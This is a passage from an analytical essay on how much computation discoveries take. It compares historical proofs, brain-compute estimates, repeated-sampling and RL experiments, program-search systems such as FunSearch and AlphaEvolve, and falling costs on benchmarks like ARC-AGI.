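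Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked them all in about 1,200 hours and showed that none could occur in that smallest map. Their method built on Kempe's flawed proof and on decades of work by Heinrich Heesch, who had struggled to get enough computer time for his own attempt. Heesch's difficulty supports the race reading, since competitors with a similar method and more computation proved the theorem first.

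The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem took far more computation. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Earlier researchers had found a colouring only up to 7,664.

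There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, too many to check one by one. Heule and his colleagues used symmetries to remove equivalent cases and split the rest into about a million smaller problems. Colouring a few numbers often forces the colours of many others, so their software could reject huge groups of colourings at once. It still ran for about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

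Neither computation was large by the standards of a modern AI lab. Appel and Haken's machines performed a few million operations a second, so they did roughly 10¹³ in 1,200 hours. The triples proof took somewhat under 10¹⁸ operations, assuming a few billion a second per core. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, at least 500 million times as much as the triples proof took. The totals for the two proofs leave out the mathematicians' thinking and any failed runs, but they show that a problem can require far more calculation than people could do by hand and still take very little computation compared with training a frontier model.

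### The effort that histories leave out

Most accounts of a discovery are about the people who made it, so they understate how much searching the field did. Suppose 100 teams work on the same problem, each tries one candidate a day, and each candidate has one chance in 1,000 of being right. The field needs to try about 1,000 candidates on average, by the 1/*p* rule. That takes around ten days, so the winning team will have tried about ten. A historian who studied only the winners would conclude that the discovery was easy, and could underestimate the searching it took by a factor of 100.

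The same problem affects accounts of why the search was narrow. Historians can point to the insight that led Watson and Crick to the double helix, but Pauling also trusted his chemical intuition and quickly built a model, which was wrong. If ten scientists each follow a different strong hunch and one is right, the winner's hunch will look like an excellent prior. To estimate how good such hunches are, we would need a full list of them made before anyone knew the answer. Histories of AI have the same gap, since the compute used to train famous systems such as AlexNet or the first transformer doesn't include their rivals' failed training runs.

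A collection of famous breakthroughs leaves out the problems that nobody has solved. Researchers have spent decades looking for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and an average over successful discoveries would include none of that work. Such a collection is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much searching the next discovery will take.

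Other errors make a search look larger than it was. Wide searches make good stories, and Edison had commercial reasons to advertise how hard he had worked. A large total may also include years of improvement after the discovery, as the dates of the lamp and catalyst trials show. The work of failed rivals doesn't always add to the total separately, because their results can become part of the winner's starting knowledge, as the results of Lilienthal's glides did for the Wrights.

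Independent discovery gives some idea of how lucky the first discoverer was. Swan and Edison made carbon lamps within a short time of each other, and Hilbert reached Einstein's equations by a different route. When two groups succeed at nearly the same time, the first probably wasn't extraordinarily lucky, so its effort is a better guide to how much work the problem required. This works less well if the groups exchange information, as Einstein and Hilbert did.

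### Counting the computation in brains

Chopra counts human thought as computation, so a narrow search by a person may still have used a lot of computation. The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power is in Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He considered values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

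If 1,000 physicists spent 20 years (about 630 million seconds) developing a major theory, and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brains would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. That is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, but the match depends heavily on the rate assumed for the brain.

| FLOP per second for one brain | 1,000 physicists for 20 years | Compared with training Grok 4 |
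| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | about 1/80 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | about the same |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁸ | about 130 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10³² | about 1.3 million times as much |

The total also depends on how many people are counted. Einstein's brain alone would have performed about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP over the eight years he worked on general relativity, or one two-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. These figures cover all of the physicists' time, including sleep and meals. Counting only 2,000 working hours a year would cut the figures by more than three-quarters, while adding the physicists' childhood and education would more than double the original figures.

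Including evolution changes the result far more. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is around 160 trillion times the physicists' total. Even divided equally among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, it comes to 10³⁰ FLOP each, so the share of 1,000 physicists would be more than a million times what their own brains did in 20 years.

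But if evolution's computation counts toward a physicist's discovery, it should also count toward an AI system's, since people designed the system and wrote the text it learned from. Adding the same 10⁴¹ FLOP to both totals doesn't show which one searches more efficiently. The figure would matter only to someone trying to produce intelligence without people or anything they had written.

A deeper problem with comparing brains and computers is that Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of what a computer would need in order to do what a brain does, including seeing, moving and understanding speech. It isn't the amount of computation a person can direct at a chosen problem. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one brain does as much in a hundredth of a second as Appel and Haken's computers did in 1,200 hours, yet a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 300,000 years to repeat that calculation.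 A brain's total computation is therefore a very poor measure of how much searching a discovery took, and the near match with Grok 4 is largely a result of choosing 1,000 physicists and 20 years.

The two totals also differ in what they cover, since the physicists' total includes the years in which they made their discovery, while Grok 4's includes only training. A fairer comparison would add the model's inference compute and a proportionate share of both its training and the physicists' education. It would also include the telescopes, X-ray machines and laboratory animals without which no amount of thinking would have produced some of the discoveries.

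## Experiments that vary the search budget of AI systems

Unlike historians of science, researchers who study AI systems can count every failed attempt and repeat a search with a hundred times as much computation. In the simplest such experiment, they give a model the same problem many times and record how often it succeeds.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on five sets of problems. Two sets were mathematical word problems, one was statements to prove in the formal language Lean, and one came from programming contests. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, was made up of real bugs in published software. The attempts were independent, so a model never saw its earlier failures. The main measure was *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

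More attempts helped on all five sets, though the models tested are now long out of date. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

Several attempts by a weak model could also be cheaper than one attempt by a strong model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model at each of the 300 faults cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of them, at about 12 cents per fix. One attempt each by the stronger GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24%, at 54 cents per fix. But further attempts soon fix far fewer faults. At the same price per attempt, making all 250 attempts at every fault would cost $540 and fix about 79 more faults than five attempts did. Those additional fixes would cost about $6.70 each, roughly 55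 times the average cost per fix for the first five attempts.

### Why the returns diminish

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the first *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. The average failure rate over a set of problems falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. They reanalysed the data on 128 of the mathematics problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each one. Once most problems had been solved, the average failure rate across the set was roughly proportional to 1/*k*ᵇ, where *b* is a constant that depends on the model and the problems.

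A small number of very hard problems cause the difference. After a few hundred attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy problems, and most of the remaining failures come from problems where *p* is tiny. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the average follows this power law if and only if the share of problems with a success probability below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ for small *x*.

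Suppose *b* is 1/2 and the share of problems with a success probability below *x* is √*x*. Then 10% of the problems have a success probability below 1%, and 1% of the problems have a success probability below 0.01%. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is about 0.89/√*k*, so halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Chance that a problem with *p* = 1% is still unsolved | Share of the whole set still unsolved |
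| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 8.8% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.00001% | 2.2% |

The median problem in this set takes four attempts on average. If 1,000 problems are spread evenly along the curve, the hardest takes about a million attempts, more than the other 999 combined. The expected number of attempts is fixed for each problem, but the number needed to solve the next one rises steeply.

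Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the hard tail exists partly because benchmark builders deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty. Researchers may also be more likely to report a neat power law than a messy curve. Open research problems don't necessarily have the same spread of difficulty, and their *p* may be too small to measure. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. That result doesn't show whether the models needed 100,000 attempts at a problem or would practically never have solved it.

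### When nobody can pick out the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the attempts, but using that answer requires finding it. A proof checker can do this for Lean proofs, and tests usually can for software. The word problems had no such verifier, so Brown and colleagues tried common substitutes, such as choosing the most frequent answer or having a second model score the answers. For one Llama 3 model on the harder word problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems for which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote will almost never choose a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

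Test programs can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could give different results for the same repair. Such errors matter more as correct answers get rarer, as in the contamination trap.

Brown and colleagues could measure coverage on the word problems only because they had an answer key. Open problems have no answer key, so coverage measured this way can greatly overstate what repeated attempts would discover.

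### Doing the search during training

Training can reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves within a family of models had about the same shape, but the better models needed fewer attempts to reach the same coverage. Going from 20% coverage to 40%, for example, would require multiplying the number of attempts by roughly the same factor for each model.

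*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far additional training can reduce the need for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by self-play, then varied how many positions each network could examine before a move. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the network was examining only one position per move. Jones found this surprising because training has to prepare a network for every position it might meet, while search only has to find a good move in the current one.

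The Hex results are also evidence about two of the meanings of "expensive". The minimum compute for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, as the steep cost reading predicts. A network with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, as in Kortum's model of research. Jones says this agreement may be a coincidence, but the race reading would predict it.

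Developers of language models can make a similar trade. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines training and repeated sampling in one budget. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs, and drawing *k* samples adds an amount proportional to 2*Nk*. Halving the number of parameters therefore halves the compute per sample. When the budget includes many samples, it is best to train a smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend.

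### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning builds search into training more directly, by training a model on its own successful attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested whether this gives models new abilities or only lets them use existing ones in fewer attempts. It compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when both were given many.

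A hypothetical example shows how the number of attempts can change which model solves more problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of seven easy problems and a 0.1% chance of solving each of three hard ones. Training raises its chance on the easy problems to 60% and lowers its chance on the hard ones to 0.001%. With one attempt per problem, the expected share of problems solved rises from 7% to 42%. With 5,000 attempts per problem, the original model solves nearly all ten, while the trained model typically solves only the seven easy ones.

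Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already produced the lines of reasoning the trained models used, but less often. They conclude that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is not limited by the original model when it uses a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

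The disagreement matters less to a lab with a limited search budget. Almost any ability is "already there" if the number of attempts is unlimited. If training raises *p* from one in a million to one in 1,000, a lab that can make only a few thousand attempts can solve a problem that was previously out of reach. The loss of variety is a more serious concern for discovery because it can make rare results unreachable, as retraining does in NOVA.

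### Ord's estimates

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how quickly the returns to reinforcement learning diminish. He used two charts that OpenAI had published of its reasoning model o1's accuracy on problems from a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added about half as many percentage points, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

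Ord argued that reinforcement learning had seemed to need little compute because labs started with so little of it. Once it makes up a large share of all training compute, he said, each further multiplication takes a huge amount of additional compute. He estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

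These estimates are uncertain partly because they rely heavily on a few published charts, whose slopes may not hold for other models or tasks. The training methods also keep changing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that methods differ in how quickly they improve a model and the level at which improvement stops. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use longer reasoning well, as Ord points out, so part of the gain from extra inference depends on earlier training.

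Even at a poor exchange rate, extra training can save compute overall if the model runs often enough. At Ord's rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning cuts the inference needed by a factor of only about three, compared with 15 in Hex. The extra training still saves compute if the model would otherwise use more than about 13 times its original reinforcement learning compute on inference. At the Hex rate, the threshold is about ten times. A model that millions of people use may easily reach either threshold, but one trained for a single open problem may not.

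### How program search works

Unlike independent attempts, program search uses some of what failed attempts reveal. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, established the method for mathematical discovery. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs programs and scores their output. For example, the program might build a network of points and lines, and the evaluator might count the lines and subtract a penalty for every triangle. The system gives a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes variations on them. The evaluator scores these, the system stores the good ones, and the loop repeats.

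Changing a network one line at a time takes far less computation than asking a language model for a new program. But Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain that searching among programs can reduce the number of candidates by a factor of thousands or even millions. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described in a few lines of code, while most mediocre ones cannot, so this kind of search favours structured objects.

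The method also depends on a score that gives partial credit to imperfect answers. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, matched the best known result on most of the 67 mathematical problems it was tested on and improved on several, but it sometimes struggled when the score didn't rise gradually towards a good answer. A conjecture that is simply proved or unproved provides much less feedback to guide the search.

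### From two million programs to 150

The number of programs per result appears to have fallen very quickly. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of FunSearch's mathematical constructions took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. In 2025, AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples. Later that year, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve found a record packing of circles in a square with about 150 samples. Taken at face value, this is a fall of more than 10,000-fold in about two years.

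The amount of computation per sample varies between systems, though. FunSearch used small models to write up to 20 lines of code, and its evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models, changes files of up to hundreds of lines, and can spend hours evaluating a program on many chips. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for comparing search strategies by tokens instead of samples.

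Even token counts leave out the evaluator's computation. Georgiev and colleagues mostly asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a good object, rather than programs that build one directly. If each program runs for 100 seconds and tries a million objects, 1,000 sampled programs try a billion objects and use about 28 hours of processor time. Much of the search therefore happens outside the language model, and the sample count doesn't include it.

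Smith's own project shows how misleading the count can be. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, looked for a better method of finding short recurring patterns in DNA. It wrote a program that beat the standard tool on 132 datasets, scoring 0.842 against 0.803 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The project used 2,151 sessions of the model, about a thousandth of the number of programs FunSearch generated, but those sessions consumed 229 million tokens. At roughly 200 tokens for a 20-line program, FunSearch's two million programs come to about 400 million tokens, leaving out its prompts. The two projects therefore used roughly similar numbers of tokens, though they had different goals.

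Smith estimates that the project's 229 million tokens would cost a few hundred dollars. The last phase of the search reached its best score after using only 10.2 million of them. The project used the rest on an earlier phase with a badly chosen test, on developing the system, and on hundreds of later sessions that found nothing better. Counting only the successful stretch would underestimate the project's token use by a factor of more than 20.

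Two systems from 2026 have costs reported in dollars. TTT-Discover retrains an open model on the single problem it is trying to solve, at a reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consults a database of past attempts and decides for itself what to try next. With $10 or $100 per task, the agent beat TTT-Discover's published results on all eight tasks where the paper compared the two directly. But it used much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, and could also search the web on two of the mathematical tasks.

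| System | Task | Reported effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FunSearch (2023) | One combinatorial construction | 2 million programs, $800–$1,400 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Many mathematical problems | Typically thousands of samples |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | Packing circles in a square | About 150 samples |
| The Little Scientist (2026) | Finding patterns in DNA | 229 million tokens, a few hundred dollars |
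| TTT-Discover (2026) | Mathematics, biology and programming | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| AgentDiscover (2026) | Mathematics, biology and programming | $10–$200 per task in the main comparisons |

None of these figures includes a share of the compute used to build the underlying model, and the dollar amounts depend on prices that have changed since 2023. The search for some new results cost less than $1,000, but these figures don't show that the cost of a discovery has fallen 10,000-fold.

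### Better search or better models?

Comparing systems that use the same model and the same budget is the best way to isolate the effect of the search method. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did this with five systems, all using Claude Opus 5, on a programming task where the goal is to reduce the number of processor cycles a program needs. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25, while the other four had reached only 1,098 to 1,174 after spending $118. Better organisation of the search therefore saved more than three-quarters of the money in this case. Spending four times as much on AgentDiscover reduced the count only to 960.

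Each of those figures comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of the gap. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that differences between search methods appear and disappear as the budget grows, and that on some tasks a different method becomes the best. A few lucky runs can also determine which method appears best. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 fixed search methods at equal budgets. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, none of the 30 was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and a complete open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve came last.

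Smith also tested how much the search procedure had contributed to the DNA result. In the full version, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the program and explain any difference from the prediction. Smith compared ten versions of this loop with the best program from 15 fresh sessions of the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat that program. The full version did worse than the fresh sessions and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The most successful version gave the model little more than the problem, the scoring method and its last attempt. Its advantage almost disappeared on a separate test with real genomic data, where the best program from any loop scored 0.877 and the best from a fresh session scored 0.876.

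Smith concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what they learned in training. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one model on one problem that people have studied for three decades. Still, the experiment is good evidence that its result came mostly from the model's prior.

The effect of a stronger model depends on the problem. On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but reached the same result for a few dollars. If the calls were of similar length, that was between a seventh and a fifteenth of what the expensive model cost. On a harder problem, only the expensive model found the most elaborate constructions.

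These comparisons suggest that better search methods can reduce the search budget needed on some tasks several-fold, and that stronger models matter most when a weak one rarely or never succeeds. Neither effect, as measured so far, comes close to 10,000-fold, so a large part of that apparent reduction must come from doing more work in each sample and from the choice of problems.

### How hard were the targets?

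The effect of problem choice is especially clear in the Thomson problem, which asks how to arrange equal electric charges on a sphere so that their total energy is as low as possible. *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported lower energies than the best in a public database for 912, 1,382 and 2,502 charges. Anthropic's Claude wrote the search programs, while the researchers chose the numbers of charges and decided when to stop.

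For 2,502 charges, the search used 58 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) and reached its final arrangement after about 12. At about five billion operations a second, 58 core-hours is roughly 10¹⁵ operations. A language model with 100 billion active parameters would perform about as many operations to process 5,000 tokens. Writing the search programs therefore probably took more computation than running them.

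Reducing the operations per candidate didn't always help. Claude designed a faster version of the search that adjusted only the charges near each change. This version found no improvement in four core-hours, whereas every version that also adjusted all the charges beat the database value within 15 minutes.

The small total isn't evidence that the new method searches more efficiently than its predecessor. For 2,502 charges, Shao and colleagues used 10 to 100 times as much computation as the previous record-holders reported using per size, and they didn't compare the two methods at equal budgets. Their search also started from the existing record, so it built on the work that had gone into finding that record. They found no improvement at thirteen other sizes.

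AlphaEvolve had earlier tried the same problem for up to about 300 charges. Researchers had searched those sizes intensively for decades, and AlphaEvolve matched their records without beating them. The records for 1,382 and 2,502 charges were set only in October 2026, by a method that was still finding improvements when its runs ended. Improving on them probably took little computation largely because people had searched those sizes so little.

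## How the cost of a result falls after it is first reached

One way to measure the discovery gap is to follow a single result over several years and compare how much computation each group used to reach it. Two older AI results have long enough histories for this, and in both cases researchers also identified which changes reduced the computation.

### Designing neural networks

In *neural architecture search*, a program looks for a good design for a neural network, including what its layers do and how they connect. It tests each candidate design by training it and measuring its accuracy. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used this method to find a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They trained 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) over 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The best design got 3.65% of the test photographs wrong.

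The next year, they and two colleagues searched only for small blocks of layers, which they repeated to make a full network. The search took 2,000 GPU-days. They estimated that the new method reduced the computation about sevenfold and that faster chips accounted for the rest of the saving. In 2018, a system called ENAS reached similar accuracy with a search that took less than half a GPU-day. Earlier searches had trained every candidate from scratch and then discarded its learned settings. ENAS trained one large network that contained all the candidates as parts, so each candidate started with settings already learned in training others.

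The computation per search therefore fell about 50,000-fold in 15 months, but choosing candidates more cleverly seems to have contributed little. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar kept the shared training and picked designs at random. Their networks had an average error of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS, one of the best search methods of the time. Random choice did well partly because people had already limited the options to designs that mostly work. The reduction came from this limit and from a test that took much less computation.

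### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years to train. In 2019, the programmer David Wu trained KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of chip. The 50-fold reduction in computation that people often cite is relative to ELF OpenGo. AlphaGo Zero's computation is harder to compare because it ran on Google's own chips.

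KataGo played 4.2 million training games, about a fifth of ELF OpenGo's 20 million, and used about an eleventh of the computation per game. To find out why, Wu removed his changes one group at a time in shorter runs. Each of the six groups had made training between 1.25 and 1.65 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about nine when multiplied together. Part of the remaining saving probably came from starting with a small network, which makes early games quick to generate, and moving to larger ones later.

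The most valuable change was to have the network predict the final score and which player would control each point on the board. A win or a loss gives one bit of information at most, while the 361 points of a finished board show where each player succeeded. Another of the six groups of changes, which reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.55, included facts about Go that Wu supplied by hand. Human knowledge saved computation here, though this doesn't refute Sutton's lesson, which is about methods that win in the long run.

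### ARC-AGI-1

More recent prices are available for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve them.

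| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

From the first row to the last, the cost fell almost 9,000-fold in 14 months while the score rose. Most of that drop comes from starting with the larger o3 run, which cost about 175 times as much as the smaller one and scored only 12 percentage points higher. Compared with the smaller run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 50 times cheaper and much more accurate.

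The o3 figures are also estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview. ARC Prize later recalculated them using o1-pro's prices and then o3-pro's. At o1-pro's price of $600 per million output tokens, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 per task. The estimated cost of the same computation can therefore differ several-fold depending on which model's prices are used.

Costs also fell steeply at lower scores. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's small o4-mini model scored 21% for about five cents a task, while a comparable result from the older o1-pro cost about $11.

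### ARC-AGI-3 and the $25,000 task

The $25,000 that *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* gives for one ARC-AGI-3 task appears to be the cost of a whole evaluation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a total cost of $26,098 for the run in which Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* says the set contains 55 games, so the average cost was about $475 a game, which makes the $25,000 figure about 50 times too high for one task.

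Astra's best result was a score of 99.9% for $18,817, or $342 a game. At the same reasoning setting, the same model had scored 54.8% for $40,705 in the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. For the better result, ARC Prize used a different harness, in which Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

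The same two changes raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. In these cases, a better method saved computation without any further training.

More reasoning could save money as well. Of the six settings ARC Prize tried with Astra, the one with the most reasoning was the cheapest in both harnesses, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. In the better harness, that setting used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. But even the $342 run cost about 19 times the roughly $18 that ARC Prize paid a person for each completed game.

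Frontier runs had been getting more expensive until then. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for a little over $10,000, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put the cost of Sol's full evaluation at close to $20,000. None of these runs is a discovery in Chopra's sense, because the designers of each game already knew how to win it.

### Prices across the market

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score changed from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token at the time. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and about twelvefold a year on contest mathematics (AIME).

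Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and changes in price should mainly reflect technical progress. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they assumed lowered costs by 30% a year.

| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | Science questions | Contest mathematics |
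| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Share from competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Share from cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, called algorithmic | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last three rows multiply to give the first. The remainder is close to the three- to fourfold drop that Chopra takes as a sign of better priors, but its error margins are wide, from about 1.5 to 7 for the science questions. It also includes the effect of everything other than chips and competition, such as better training data and distillation. On a test of software repairs, Gundlach and colleagues had too few models to rule out the possibility that there was no fall.

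The price of matching the best scores fell fastest. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits the discovery gap interpretation, since models had reached the highest scores most recently.

Other estimates differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This matches an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who looked for the cheapest way to complete a task across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu averaged list prices across the market, whereas a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will see prices fall faster.

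Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish whether it had fallen. Zhu withdrew a claim in an earlier version of the paper that it had. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu couldn't tell whether models had needed more or fewer tokens before then. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's comparison, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

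Per-token list prices for individual models fell only about 7% a year once the models were on sale. Half of the total fall in the per-token index came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

### Cheaper results and a dearer frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. These rates are rough because they come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Both trends can hold because each new record takes more computation than the last. If the price of a fixed score falls fivefold in a year while the price of a record rises fivefold, the new record would have cost 25 times as much as the old one at last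 year's prices.

Chopra can cite these data to show that the cost of records is rising, and his opponents can cite them to show how soon each record becomes cheap. The data support the steep cost reading, at least for benchmark scores, and are consistent with a discovery gap. They do not support the large bill reading, since the cost of a record can rise tenfold and still be a few hundred dollars.

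Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier models cost more to run mainly because they now complete longer tasks. On tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, the computation costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen as models have improved. Frontier models may therefore not be getting more expensive relative to the work they do.

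### How fast do training methods improve?

The prices above are for running finished models, but the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has also fallen. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The estimate was uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months. A later study by Ho and others at Epoch AI used many benchmarks instead and found a faster but broadly consistent rate.

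In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a much faster decline. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated that the least training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 16- and 60-fold a year. He called this decline catch-up progress and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. His estimate includes all the training after a model has learned to predict text, which Ho's first study largely left out. It also counts in full what a small model gains by learning from a larger model's answers.

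Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and others started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. With this included, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold at the largest scale.

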